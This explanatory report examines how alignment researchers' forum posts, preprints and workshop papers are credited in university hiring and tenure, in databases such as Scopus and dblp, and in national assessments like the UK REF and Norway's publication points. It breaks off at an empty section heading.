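# Career incentives for AI safety researchers whose work is not formally published

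## What alignment researchers write and what universities count as a publication

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. Alignment research is the part of the field that tries to make these systems act in accordance with human values. Much of what alignment researchers write appears on discussion forums, preprint servers and company websites, and never reaches a journal or conference proceedings, which is what universities usually mean by a publication. How much this harms an author's career depends on where the author works and who later reads their list of works.

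Some alignment researchers work in universities, in groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. Academics choose their own questions but have little computing power and earn less than researchers at AI companies. A doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on how the field has grown apart from academia. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic pay more and own the most capable models, but OpenAI and DeepMind have tightened their control over what staff may publish. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research rely largely on donations, as do many independent researchers, who work on grants, fellowships or savings without a post at a university or company.

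People move between these settings. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and then went to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A record that impressed readers in one setting may later be judged by very different readers in another.

### One result in five forms

Suppose a researcher finds in April 2026 that a few hours of further training on harmless text makes a language model stop refusing dangerous requests. She can publish the finding in any of five forms, and may well use several in turn.

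The quickest way to share alignment research is to post it on LessWrong, a discussion site many alignment researchers use, or on the Alignment Forum, its more selective offshoot. The post goes online the same day, without an editor's approval. Any checking is done afterwards by readers who comment and vote, and it can be close for a popular post but doesn't happen if nobody is interested. The post has a web address but no DOI (digital object identifier), the permanent code that still leads to a paper after its address changes.

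A preprint is a manuscript that its authors put on a public server before peer review, or without it. In peer review, other researchers in the field read a paper and advise an editor or committee whether to accept it. *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that preprint servers screen only for basic problems, such as plagiarism or offensive content, and typically post a paper within a few days. arXiv, the server that most AI researchers use, assigns every paper a DOI. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints on arXiv later come out in a peer-reviewed venue. The career question matters most for the remaining papers, for which the preprint is the final version.

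She might instead send a short paper to a workshop, a one-day meeting attached to a large conference. *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) describes the workshops at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, as a venue for discussing work in progress. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by the same organisers, says each workshop should recruit enough reviewers to give every paper three reviews, with nobody reading more than three papers. It suggests 29 August as the submission date and requires decisions by 29 September. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, allowed about the same time between submission and decision for its 2026 workshops, from 30 January to 1 March.

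All NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, which means their authors are free to publish the same work elsewhere. They could not do so after publishing in an archival venue, which publishes the final version of record. But workshop papers do not appear in the conference proceedings, the conference gives them no permanent identifier, and each workshop's organisers decide whether to show them online.

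A paper at the main conference is different, although both carry the NeurIPS name. NeurIPS set 6 May 2026 as its deadline for full papers and 24 September for decisions, about four and a half months later. In between, it scheduled the release of reviews for 22 July and, from 27 July, a discussion among authors, reviewers and the area chair who oversees them. Accepted papers go into an archival volume. The bibliography dblp shows an ISBN for the 2022 volume, but DOIs for individual papers have been less consistent. Registrations with Crossref, one of the agencies that handle DOIs, appear to have stopped after 2007, and the later printer seems to offer its own DOIs.

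This timetable favours workshops. A researcher who missed the 6 May deadline could still send her paper to a NeurIPS workshop in late August and have an answer within a month, but she had to wait a year for her next chance at the main conference. A researcher who submitted in May had to decide whether to submit the paper to a workshop 26 days before she learned whether the main conference would accept it. She could not count on presenting it at both, because the organisers do not want workshops to repeat work from the main conference.

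The last form is the journal article. An editor sends the manuscript to referees, usually two or three, and may ask for several rounds of revision. In *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure* (1999), the Computing Research Association (CRA), which today represents nearly 300 North American departments, laboratories and companies, put the time to print at one to two years. Newer machine learning journals take submissions all year round, and some of their papers are also presented at conferences. NeurIPS (2026) announced 88 journal papers for presentation at that year's meeting, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. A journal article usually has a DOI, and it is the one form of the five that scholars in every discipline recognise.

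Even the fast routes to publication are slow for people who expect AI to change the world within a few years. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that the quickest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years outside frontier AI.

### Which databases list the work

Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) write in *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers*, a report for the CRA, that the number of papers in computing has grown so much that some peers can no longer evaluate a colleague's whole output critically, and that counting papers has become more common as a result. Common sources for these counts are Google Scholar, a free search engine; dblp, which covers computer science; and Scopus, a database from the publisher Elsevier that covers all disciplines.

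| Form | Google Scholar | dblp | Scopus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Unlikely, unless the author also posts it as a paper | No | No |
| Preprint on arXiv | Yes | Yes, if filed under computer science; labelled "informal" | On some authors' profiles, outside all counts |
| Non-archival workshop paper | Yes, if a suitable site hosts it | As "informal", if at all | No |
| Main conference paper | Yes | Yes | Yes, for proceedings with full papers that Scopus covers |
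| Journal article | Yes | Yes, if dblp covers the journal | Yes, if Scopus has selected the journal |

Google Scholar is the least restrictive of the three. Its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* require a site to consist primarily of scholarly articles, including journal papers, preprints and technical reports. The guidelines do not mention forum posts, but a site full of general discussion probably does not meet this requirement. An author can easily get around this by putting the text of a forum post on a personal web page as a PDF, with a title, the authors' names and a list of references. Google's software should normally find it within several weeks.

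dblp classifies papers by whether they were reviewed. Its editors list preprints and contributions to informal workshops under "Informal and Other Publications", but group reviewed workshop papers with conference papers because they find it hard or impossible to distinguish workshops from conferences. dblp adds arXiv papers once a month, and only from the computer science categories, so it would omit an alignment paper filed solely under statistics. It never merges a preprint with its published version, so a hasty reader can count the same work twice.

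Scopus is the least favorable database for a record made up of preprints. According to Elsevier's help page *What are preprints?*, last updated in August 2024, Scopus shows preprints only for authors who already have peer-reviewed work in the database. It excludes them from publication counts, citation counts and the h-index (the largest number h for which an author has h papers with at least h citations each), and it does not record citations to or from them. If an independent researcher had twenty widely cited preprints and no reviewed paper, none of that work would appear in Scopus. Adding one reviewed paper to the database would make the preprints visible but would not include them in the totals.

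New venues can also have difficulty getting listed in databases. The standards of dblp include serious peer review, a regular publishing history, and the backing of an established publisher or professional society. About a third of the titles proposed to Scopus each year meet its technical criteria, and its selection board accepts half of those. Researchers who publish in the first issues of a new journal therefore cannot be sure that either database will list their papers.

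### Why computer scientists publish at conferences

In most disciplines, researchers give talks at conferences and publish their finished work in journals. The written record of a talk is often an abstract, which the speaker typically writes before finishing the research. Computer scientists came to treat the conference paper as the finished work. The 1999 CRA memo gave several reasons, including speed: a conference paper took seven months to reach print, while a journal article took one to two years. Conference papers also had four or five reviewers, compared with two or three for a journal article, and their authors had to present them to peers. The leading conferences were generally more selective than the leading journals. The memo acknowledged that page limits were tight and that authors had little time to polish their papers.

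It also argued that computer scientists mostly study things people have made. Anyone can make something new, as the computer scientist Fred Brooks had pointed out, so a researcher has to show that the new thing is better. Experimentalists do this by building a program or a chip and letting colleagues try it. A journal article passes on what a colleague could learn by running the program, but more slowly and less directly. Theorists, whose work looks more like mathematics, kept extending conference papers into journal articles, and universities found these researchers easier to assess.

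The CRA speaks for computing departments and has an obvious interest in the conclusion, and its figures came from a 1994 report. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), a short paper for deans, provosts and other senior leaders, still calls rigorously reviewed conferences the field's primary venue. Amato and colleagues rate these conferences level with journals or above, and report acceptance rates that are often below 20%. They also acknowledge that organisers and editors struggle to find reviewers with the right expertise, so the number of reviews is probably less informative today.

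Computer science professors know that conference papers count as publications, but a dean or a panel of chemists, historians and economists may mistake them for talks. This can do serious harm to a candidate for tenure, which is a permanent post. To prevent it, the computer science department at Swarthmore, an American liberal arts college, sends the CRA's short paper to the college's tenure committee with each candidate's file, under its *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*. Some branches of computing have gone further and put papers through journal review before they are presented at a conference. Amato and colleagues list more consistent recognition by funders among the advantages of that model, and longer review times among its disadvantages.

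The explanation that Swarthmore's committee receives covers reviewed conferences, so it is little help with most alignment work. The CRA's list of other worthwhile outputs includes software, datasets, benchmarks, "early dissemination" and even museum exhibits, but not forum posts or company reports, unless those count as "early dissemination". A reader who has just learned that NeurIPS is prestigious may also give a non-archival workshop paper the credit due to a main conference paper, or may suspect the candidate of trying to pass it off as one.

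### Three meanings of "does not count"

When researchers complain that a preprint or a forum post "does not count", they may be describing exclusion, discounting or invisibility.

A university that defines a publication as an article in an archival journal excludes all other work, however good, and a sympathetic evaluator cannot override the rule. A university can also exclude work unintentionally. If it ranks staff by their Scopus citation counts, it excludes preprints, even if its regulations never mention them.

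Discounting occurs when the rules allow work to count but the people who apply them give it little weight. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 15 computing researchers. One, a master's student, had an adviser with a background in chemistry who saw little value in preprints and much more in the prestige of a peer-reviewed venue. Another, about to start as an assistant professor, wanted his papers out "whether it's arXiv or not", so that citations would begin to accumulate before his annual reviews. Fifteen interviews are too few to establish which attitude is more common, but they do show that written rules are a poor guide to what evaluators reward. Evaluators sometimes have a legitimate reason to discount preprints. Amato and colleagues warn that unreviewed preprints can help researchers build a record that looks impressive but rests on dubious or fraudulent items.

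Invisibility means the evaluator never comes across the work. The rules may allow it and the evaluator might have admired it, but a search in Scopus or dblp doesn't find it. This looks much like discounting, because in both cases the candidate gets no credit and nobody points to a rule.

Each of these problems has a different remedy. The researcher with the finding about refusals can make her forum post visible in an afternoon by turning it into a properly laid-out PDF or a preprint. If a panel discounts the post, she needs someone the panel trusts to explain why the work matters, and the panel may still reasonably ask why no reviewer has checked it. If the rules exclude the post, she can either publish in a form they accept or look for a job where they do not apply.

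## University hiring, tenure and promotion

A new assistant professor in North America usually has about six years to earn tenure, and normally has to leave if the university refuses it. The university judges research, teaching and service (committee work, reviewing and public activities). *Preparing for tenure at a research-intensive university* (Boyce and Aguilera, 2021) advises new biomedical faculty to start planning their case on their first day. The same advice makes sense for an alignment researcher, because journals are slow and someone who spends the first four years on forum posts has little time left to build a record of peer-reviewed work.

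### How a tenure case proceeds

A tenure or promotion case typically goes to outside reviewers, then to the department, a college committee, the dean and finally the provost, the university's chief academic officer. The computer science department at Southeast Missouri State University wrote its *Criteria for Tenure and Promotion and Post-Professorial Merit* (2022) to help committees and administrators at all these levels. The criteria also had to pass the same levels. The department approved them on 2 March 2022 and the provost on 22 July. A department there that wanted to credit preprints would therefore need the agreement of people outside computing.

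The candidate assembles a file with a CV, statements on research and teaching, and a list of works. The computer science department at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS) also asks for the candidate's Google Scholar page, or an equivalent list of works and citation counts (*CS RPT Criteria*, 2020). A widely cited preprint looks as good on that page as a conference paper with the same number of citations, but a forum post probably doesn't appear there. Oregon State University's *EECS General Promotion and Tenure Manual* (2023) requires candidates in electrical engineering and computer science to submit their top three papers. Even if a department allows a preprint among the three, it takes the place of a reviewed paper.

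The department then asks researchers elsewhere to assess the candidate's work. The CRA argued in 1999 that publication is only indirect evidence of a paper's importance, because it shows that an editor and some reviewers thought the work good enough. It treated letters from people who know the work as the main direct evidence. Amato and colleagues recommend four or five letters for a promotion and expect the letter writers to know all the candidate's scholarly work, including software and datasets.

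Unreviewed work probably has its best chance in evaluation letters. Suppose the researcher who found that harmless training can undo refusals is now an assistant professor, and engineers at an AI company changed their methods after reading her forum post. One of those engineers could explain this in a letter, and where she posted the finding would hardly matter. But her university would have to accept the letter for it to count. In 1999 some universities refused letters from anyone outside academia, and Amato and colleagues still urge universities to accept at least some from industry and government laboratories. They want evaluators from all sectors, but that recommendation does not name nonprofits, where a good deal of alignment research takes place.

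A letter writer may also be too close to the candidate. The CRA suggested asking collaborators, competitors and users, because they know the work best, and accepted that some would be biased. Alignment is a small field, so a department may struggle to find a well-informed writer who has never worked with the candidate or relied on the same donors. Acceptance by anonymous reviewers is then more useful to the department than it would be in a large field.

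Next, the tenured members of the department discuss the case and vote. They are the readers most likely to know how a NeurIPS workshop differs from the main conference, and that a preprint can be the final version of an important result. But they may not be able to judge the result itself, since a specialist in databases may know little about alignment. A preprint's reception therefore depends largely on whether a colleague has read it and will vouch for it.

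Unreviewed work is at its weakest before the college committee, whose members come from several disciplines. *The evaluation of scholarship in academic promotion and tenure processes* (Schimanski and Alperin, 2018) discusses Suber's criticism of committees that judge the prestige of the journal instead of the article. Suber acknowledges that committee members can't all be experts in the candidate's field and often have too many cases to read each one closely. They have no journal name to go by when they assess a preprint, and they can't interpret the hundreds of votes a forum post may have received. The department can help by explaining the work in advance. Amato and colleagues advise departments with interdisciplinary candidates to write down how they will evaluate those candidates fairly, for example in the chair's letter, and a chair could do the same for an alignment researcher.

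The provost usually makes the final decision or recommends one to the president and governing board. By then the file contains several reports, and the provost may read little of the research. An unreviewed result is unlikely to help unless someone has already argued for it.

Preprints and workshop papers are more useful in the interim review that many assistant professors face after about three years than in the tenure review. *Incentivizing Quality and Impact* (Friedman and Schneider, 2015), a memo adopted by the board of the Computing Research Association, recommends that interim reviews accept presentations of work in progress, working prototypes and papers under revision as evidence of steady progress. The same kind of evidence may not be enough for tenure in the sixth year, even for a candidate whose interim review went well.

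### What universities write in their criteria

Several large studies have examined written promotion criteria, although none is specifically about computer science. In *How significant are the public dimensions of faculty work*, Alperin, Muñoz Nieves and colleagues (2019) drew a random sample of 165 institutions in the United States and Canada, divided into research-intensive universities, master's universities and colleges that focus on undergraduates. They searched websites and emailed faculty, and obtained 864 documents from 129 of the institutions. Of these, 370 applied to a whole institution and 494 came from 381 departments, schools and other units at 60 universities. At each of the other 69, at least one faculty member told them that no unit-level document existed.

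| Type of institution | Institutions with documents | Mention metrics such as citations or acceptance rates | Mention the journal impact factor | Mention open access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-intensive | 57 | 75% | 40% | 4 institutions |
| Master's | 39 | 41% | 18% | 2 institutions |
| Undergraduate | 33 | 15% | 0% | None |

The journal impact factor is roughly the average number of citations to a journal's articles from the previous two years. *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure* (McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues, 2019) examines how universities treat it in the same documents. Of the 30 institutions that mentioned it, 26 supported its use in at least one document, 4 expressed caution, and none prohibited it. McKiernan and colleagues counted phrases such as "impact factor" and "high-impact journal" but not "top-tier journal", so they probably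 underestimated how many evaluators have impact factors in mind.

An environmental institute at Loyola University Chicago scored articles by multiplying their citations by the journal's impact factor, so an article with 50 citations in a journal with an impact factor of 3 would score 150. This formula cannot score a preprint or a NeurIPS paper, however often it is cited, because neither has an impact factor. The science faculty at the University of Alberta uses a criterion that suits computer scientists better. It accepts a refereed venue's acceptance rate as a measure of quality, which favours selective conferences but still does not help preprints.

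*Opportunities for review, promotion, and tenure reform*, by McKiernan, Alperin and colleagues, reports that over 90% of the institutions studied mentioned traditional outputs such as journal articles, books and conference proceedings in their review, promotion and tenure documents. Between 5% and 23% mentioned preprints, depending on the type of institution, and between 36% and 65% mentioned software. Many of the documents that mentioned preprints or software made clear that they would count for less than traditional outputs.

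Alperin and colleagues found that only six institutions mentioned open access, and most of those did so as a warning. The anthropology department at Purdue University said it would scrutinise self-published, inadequately refereed, open-access and online writing, which "may be given little or no stature as evidence of scholarly accomplishment". That would include forum posts, which are both self-published and online. Sociologists at the University of Central Florida more sensibly cared about the rigour of the review and the quality of the paper, whatever the medium. An alignment paper in a free online journal with serious reviewers should satisfy them, but a forum post would not.

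A university may also classify public writing as service, which usually counts for less than research or teaching. The word "community" appeared in documents from 87% of the institutions and "public" in 75%, mostly in connection with service. Psychologists at the University of Guelph, for instance, treated articles in popular magazines as service to the community. A committee might classify a forum post the same way, even if it contains new experiments. Faculty are often unsure how much such work counts. A participant in the focus groups for *Public engagement*, a study of faculty experiences, said "I know what a publication does to my tenure file," but did not know what public engagement would do to it.

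Medical schools and other biomedical faculties show a similar preference for traditional work. In *Academic criteria for promotion and tenure in biomedical sciences faculties*, Rice, Raffoul and colleagues (2020) randomly selected 170 universities from the 854 in an international ranking. Of these, 146 had biomedical faculties, and the researchers obtained usable guidelines for 92. They checked these guidelines for five traditional criteria and seven more progressive ones.

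Of the 92 guidelines, 95% mentioned peer-reviewed publications, 67% grant funding, 48% a national or international reputation, 37% the order of authors and 28% journal impact factors. Among the progressive criteria, only citations (26%) and allowances for leave (37%) were at all common. Three guidelines mentioned alternative measures of sharing research, such as attention on social media, one mentioned data sharing, and none mentioned open access, the registration of studies or reporting guidelines. Rice and colleagues did not look for preprints specifically. Their results are less certain for Europe and Asia, where universities made their guidelines available much less often than in North America.

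Researchers outside North America may be assessed under national rules. In *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025) examined 532 policies on promotion to full professor from 121 countries. They estimated that 92% of policies use quantitative measures of research and 77% use qualitative ones, such as peer review or a written description of the work. In the Global North, their group of richer countries, 89% of universities' own policies included a qualitative measure, compared with 34% of national policies. That group included only 24 national policies, but the difference suggests that experts have less opportunity under national rules to explain a preprint's importance.

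Written criteria don't fully show how committees decide. When McKiernan and colleagues surveyed faculty at 55 institutions, respondents said that a journal's readership mattered most to them when they chose where to publish, but thought their colleagues cared more about prestige. Older and tenured faculty, who are more likely to sit on committees, gave less weight to prestige and metrics. Some junior researchers may therefore be avoiding unusual venues because they overestimate how much senior faculty care about prestige. But senior faculty may also understate how much prestige influences them, since people like to think they are less impressed by it than others are.

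### Advice and rules in computer science

In its 1999 memo, the CRA tried to free computing departments from counting journal articles. In 2015 it advised them not to rely on counts of any kind. Friedman, Schneider and their committee, who had interviewed more than 75 heads of academic and industrial computing units, recommended judging a tenure candidate on the three to five most important publications. A department could include systems and other artifacts (things a researcher builds, such as programs, chips or robots) among these. Outside reviewers would comment on these works in particular.

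This would suit an alignment researcher with a few influential papers and a widely used tool for testing models. It could hurt someone who contributes to many projects but leads none, as Friedman and Schneider acknowledged. They also predicted that pressure for larger numbers would return. Ten years later, Amato and colleagues reported that counting had become more common, so the advice seems to have had limited effect.

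For artifacts, Amato and colleagues suggest looking at downloads, users, patents and licences, but they want experts to make the final judgement because a program can be popular without containing a new idea. They also discuss preprints that are cited more than their later reviewed versions, and ask authors to link the two. They offer no comparable advice for preprints that never have a reviewed version, which is the usual difficulty with alignment work.

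Some departments have adopted parts of the CRA's advice. American University's *Computer Science TPR Guidelines* (2023) cite the 1999 memo, describe conference papers as "acceptable as a record of progress for computer scientists", and list software, robots, games and computer-based art as artifacts. Swarthmore College's *CS Department Promotion Guidelines* recognise that publication rates and "other artifacts of scholarly output" vary between branches of computing.

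Peer review does not guarantee credit either. UCCS recognises peer-reviewed video games, graphics and films as creative work in computer science, but it gives no credit for them towards tenure or promotion and reserves them for faculty who already have tenure. At American University, the same game could help a candidate.

The computer science department at Whitman College, a liberal arts college in Washington State, says in its 2016 guidelines that workshops "vary dramatically", from highly competitive conferences with archival proceedings to working sessions whose papers typically get "a lesser standard of peer review". It asks candidates to explain which kind they mean. A candidate with a non-archival NeurIPS workshop paper should explain this even to departments that don't ask.

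The computer science department at Saint Louis University lists "nonrefereed papers and books" and "published software" as additional evidence of scholarship, along with seminar talks, reviews and patents. A preprint would presumably count as a nonrefereed paper. It would strengthen a candidate's file, but the word "additional" suggests that it would not be enough on its own. The departments discussed here are a small sample, and several are at institutions that focus on teaching. Leading machine learning departments may well give more credit to a famous preprint.

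### Getting hired in the first place

Search committees compare many applicants in a short time. Their members mostly come from the hiring department, so they are less likely than a college tenure committee to misunderstand a conference paper. Friedman and Schneider advise search committees to judge each applicant on one or two top publications, together with the research statement, the letters and the rest of the application. The memo advises applicants to choose publications in which they played a significant role. It allows for artifacts at tenure but does not mention them in its advice on choosing publications for hiring.

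A preprint is particularly useful to an applicant whose best work is still under review. The committee can read it and letter writers can refer to it months before the review ends. A forum post can help if a committee member already follows alignment research, but an applicant can't count on that.

There appears to be no published data on how many papers successful machine learning candidates have, or where those papers appeared. The best available evidence is on the previous jobs of new faculty across computing. According to CRA survey figures in Amato and colleagues, 33% of new assistant professors in 2024 had completed a postdoc (a temporary research post after the doctorate), up from 15% in 2018, while 30% came straight from a PhD, down from 38%. Amato and colleagues attribute the change partly to a shortage of faculty positions and to programmes that funded postdocs during lean years.

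An applicant who has done a postdoc has had more time to publish, so the change probably makes it harder for applicants with few papers to compete. It may also affect people who come from industry or nonprofits. The share of new professors who fit neither description fell from 47% to 37%. Some of them presumably came from companies or other universities, but without knowing who applied, it is impossible to say whether committees became less interested in them.

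The number of papers that counts as a good record varies by topic. Amato and colleagues note that students in some areas of computing publish two or three papers in a whole PhD, while students in other areas publish several a year. A theorist who works on alignment can therefore look unproductive next to someone who runs machine learning experiments. Amato and colleagues ask departments to describe the standards of each subdiscipline openly in their hiring and promotion materials. CSRankings ranks departments by counting papers at selected conferences, so a department that wants to rise in the ranking has a further reason to prefer the applicant with more papers.

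### Reform

Many universities have promised to change how they judge researchers. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) dates from a cell biology meeting in 2012. It recommends that institutions not use impact factors as a substitute for judging individual articles, and that they make clear that a paper's content matters much more than which journal published it. In Europe, the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) has gathered similar commitments since 2022.

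When McKiernan and colleagues published their study in 2019, over 1,400 organisations and 14,000 individuals had signed DORA, but none of the institutions in their sample had. By January 2026, 3,500 organisations and 23,000 individuals had signed, according to Vince Bielski of RealClearInvestigations, an American news site. CoARA had about 700 organisations, including 27% of the European universities that award doctorates.

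The University of Maryland's psychology department is an American example of reform within a department, where tenure cases begin. Michael Dougherty, a professor there, examined 45,000 papers from about 200 journals for statistical errors and weak evidence, and found no sign that journals with higher impact factors published better research. He told Bielski that some colleagues had asked why a system that worked for them would not work for everyone else, but he eventually won the department over to reforms meant to sideline the impact factor.

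Pressure from funders has helped elsewhere. The Wellcome Trust, a large British research charity, gives grants only to researchers at institutions that have reformed how they assess researchers. Steve Russell, who led the reforms at Cambridge, said that change happens very quickly when funders expect it.

It is much less clear whether committees now reach different decisions. A signature does not show that anyone has received tenure who would previously have been denied it, and nobody seems to have systematically counted such cases. Alex Rushforth of Leiden University, who co-authored the study behind the CoARA figures, is enthusiastic about CoARA's progress but told Bielski that "signing CoARA is one thing and implementing culture change is quite another thing."

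An alignment researcher might gain less from these reforms than a biologist, even if committees follow them. Impact factors were never the main obstacle in computer science, where conferences do not have them. A committee that stops looking at journal names might judge a preprint more fairly but still require peer review for every publication. The reforms that reward researchers for sharing papers and data freely are more promising, since a preprint is a freely shared paper.

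### Why committees count reviewed papers

Counting peer-reviewed papers is a crude way to judge a candidate, but it can protect her from her colleagues. Some universities assess collegiality, roughly how well someone works with others, in addition to research, teaching and service. *The role of collegiality in academic review, promotion, and tenure* (Dawson, Morales and colleagues, 2022) warns that collegiality is hard to assess and that a department could misuse it to stifle dissent. An assistant professor who argues that her colleagues' AI research is dangerous has reason to worry about this. Those colleagues would find it harder to dismiss her work as poor if anonymous reviewers elsewhere had accepted ten of her papers.

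However, numbers can also reflect favouritism. Lim and colleagues point out that citations reflect social networks and many subjective decisions. The problem may be worse for votes on a forum where the author and many readers know each other.

The other advantage of reviewed papers is that committee members do not have to judge work they do not understand. A chemist on a college committee cannot tell whether an alignment preprint contains a serious mistake, but can reasonably assume that a good conference found reviewers who looked for mistakes in a paper it accepted. In *Promotion and tenure for medical physicists*, a published debate, Jinzhong Yang extends this defence to the impact factor. He cites a survey in which American physicians rated nine general medical journals, and argues that impact factors correlate with journals' quality and reputation.

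The evidence against him is fairly strong. McKiernan and colleagues cite several studies in which journals with higher impact factors did no better on methodological quality, and some in which they did worse. But these studies, like Dougherty's, compare reviewed journals with one another. They give committees a good reason to stop ranking journals by impact factor, but they don't justify treating an unreviewed preprint as equal to a reviewed paper.

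Dishonest researchers can also exploit a count of reviewed papers. Amato and colleagues suspect that counting has encouraged fake conferences, journals that exist only to collect papers, and rings of reviewers who approve each other's work. A committee can guard against this by reading a few of the candidate's papers, as Friedman and Schneider recommended, but this requires members or letter writers who understand them.

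## National research assessments and rankings that count papers

Unlike tenure committees, governments and ranking sites judge whole departments. A good result brings a university money, applicants or prestige, which gives it a reason to hire and promote people whose publications will improve the result. These systems can therefore influence where an alignment researcher publishes even if she never deals with them.

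Some assessments ask experts to read a selection of each department's work, as the United Kingdom's Research Excellence Framework (REF) does every few years. Others count papers in approved venues without reading them. Norway used to distribute part of its university funding this way. The China Computer Federation publishes a list of venues that universities can use for their own counts, and the website CSRankings counts papers itself.

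### What the Research Excellence Framework accepts

Funders use REF results to help allocate about £2 billion of public research funding each year. The team running the next exercise published its final guidance on 11 November 2026 (REF 2029, 2026), and universities must submit their work by November 2028. The detailed rules on research outputs, the REF's term for papers, books, software and other finished work, are in REF 2029 (2025), whose January 2026 version was open to small revisions. Outputs make up 55% of a department's overall result. Each department chooses which outputs to submit, at a rate of 2.5 for each full-time researcher or the equivalent in part-timers, so a department with 30 full-time researchers submits 75.

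The rules define research as "a process of investigation leading to new insights, effectively shared", and do not require peer review. Universities can submit software, datasets, policy analyses and several kinds of report. The work must have become public between 1 January 2021 and 31 December 2028, and the university must have employed someone who made a significant contribution to it. Panels may not rate an output higher or lower because of its form.

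Preprints fit the definition, though they are not among the examples, and earlier exercises accepted them. Solent University's copy of the 2021 categories includes "working paper", which could be a preprint, a paper in a university's repository or something self-published. In a University of Cambridge table for an earlier exercise, preprints that no journal has formally published are also listed as eligible. A forum post that reports a new experiment, or a report that a company has made public, could presumably qualify on the same terms. A university may also submit a confidential report that a researcher wrote for a company, if the company agrees to let the panel read it.

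In one respect, a preprint is easier to submit to the REF than a reviewed paper. According to the University of Birmingham's *REF and open access*, only journal articles and conference papers with an ISSN (the serial number of a journal or series) must be free to read. Forgetting to deposit a free copy can therefore stop a department from submitting a conference paper, but not a preprint.

Panels grade each output for originality, significance and rigour, from one star for nationally recognised work to four stars for world-leading work. Birmingham City University's *How REF is measured* explains that only three-star and four-star work earns funding. A paper with four authors counts as a whole output, and each author's university may submit it. But if a department submits both a preprint and the conference paper that grew out of it, the panel assesses the shared material only once and may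 grade the second item unclassified, the lowest result.

### What universities submit

Universities make little use of this freedom. In *Cultivating conformity or promoting pluralism?* (2026), Farrand Carrapico and Wolff report that 157 institutions submitted 185,594 outputs in 2021, and that 152,367 of these (82%) were journal articles. Non-traditional outputs, such as exhibitions, performances and digital artefacts, made up 2.4%, down from 3.0% in 2014.

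Farrand Carrapico and Wolff give no national figure for working papers, the category that included preprints. In politics and international studies, their own field, only nine of the more than 4,000 outputs that universities submitted were working papers. Computing departments may well have submitted a larger share, since preprints are common in computer science.

Low grades do not seem to explain the shortage of unusual outputs. Panels gave four stars to 44% of digital artefacts and 32% of exhibitions and performances, compared with 34% of journal articles and 48% of books and chapters. This evidence is limited, because universities probably submitted only the artefacts they felt sure about, and most of the unusual work went to the arts and humanities panels, whose members see a lot of it. The grades are also weak evidence of how panels treat preprints, because panels don't expect films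 to have been through a journal and may wonder why a paper has not.

Farrand Carrapico and Wolff want universities to submit a wider range of work, and they mostly blame caution for the current narrow range. Nearly half of UK universities faced deficits in 2025/26, and a disappointing grade costs them money. Former panel members admitted being unsure how to score some unusual outputs. The politics panel liked the few it received but wanted more explanation of some. But REF 2021's *Annex K* allowed departments to add up to 300 words where the research process was not clear from the work.

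The person choosing a department's outputs has to guess years in advance how the panel will grade them. As in a tenure case, acceptance by NeurIPS offers some reassurance, whereas with a preprint someone in the department has to read it and take responsibility for the guess. A nervous research director might therefore pick the conference paper, even under rules that treat the two alike.

The organisers have tried to make it easier to submit non-traditional work to the next exercise. All the subject panels now have members with experience of such work, and each panel had to discuss examples it would accept. The rules also allow a single output to have several components. Farrand Carrapico and Wolff recommend this kind of portfolio, with a short narrative connecting the parts, as a safer way to submit unusual work. Twelve forum posts on one research question might make a respectable portfolio,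 even though any one of them would look slight beside a journal article.

A department may also prefer to use influential work in an impact case study rather than as an output. The REF uses these case studies to assess the effects of research outside academia, and a top grade for a case study is worth more than a top grade for an output. If engineers at an AI company changed their training methods because of a forum post, the department might describe the change in a case study and submit a conference paper as the output.

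Nobody yet knows exactly how much funding a top grade will bring after 2029. Christopher Smith, the government's choice to run Research England, which distributes this funding in England, told MPs he expects a simpler formula to be ready when the results come out (Times Higher Education, *Incoming Research England chief eyes simpler REF-funding link*).

### How Norway counted papers

Norway's system was much easier to predict. A national register lists approved journals, series and publishers, and puts each at level 1 or at the more prestigious level 2. The University of Oslo gives these weights for publications reported from 2015:

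| Publication | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Article in a journal or series | 1 | 3 |
| Chapter in an edited book | 0.7 | 1 |
| Monograph | 5 | 8 |

An institution earns only part of the weight if some of the authors work elsewhere. Each combination of an author and an institution is one author share, so a researcher who lists two universities produces two shares. The formula is:

points = weight × √(the institution's author shares ÷ all author shares)

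Cristin's *Calculation of points for academic publications* multiplies the points for papers with international co-authors by 1.3. A level 1 article with four authors, one of them at Oslo, earns Oslo √(1/4), or 0.5 points. If one of the other authors works abroad, Oslo earns 0.65.

The square root was a response to complaints that the older formula penalised collaboration, but it inflates the total credit for papers shared between universities. A level 1 article by one author earns one point, while an article by four authors at four Norwegian universities earns 0.5 points for each university, or two points in total. *The new Norwegian incentive system for publication* (Haugen and Sandnes, 2016) showed that institutions gain credit by adding authors, and that the gain grows with the number of authors a paper already has.

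Norway stopped using these points to fund universities in 2025, as Kanalregisteret's *Academic publishing is no longer part of the funding of higher education* (2024) explains. The government had based each year's payments on figures from two years earlier, so publications from 2023 were the first to earn nothing. It kept the points for hospitals and for research institutes, both public and private. Norwegian institutes, unlike universities, therefore still have a direct financial reason to prefer reviewed papers.

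The Research on Research Institute describes the system as an assessment of whole institutions. The indicator was never a formula for promoting individuals, but universities must still report their publications, and a head of department can look up a candidate's points.

### The China Computer Federation's list and CSRankings

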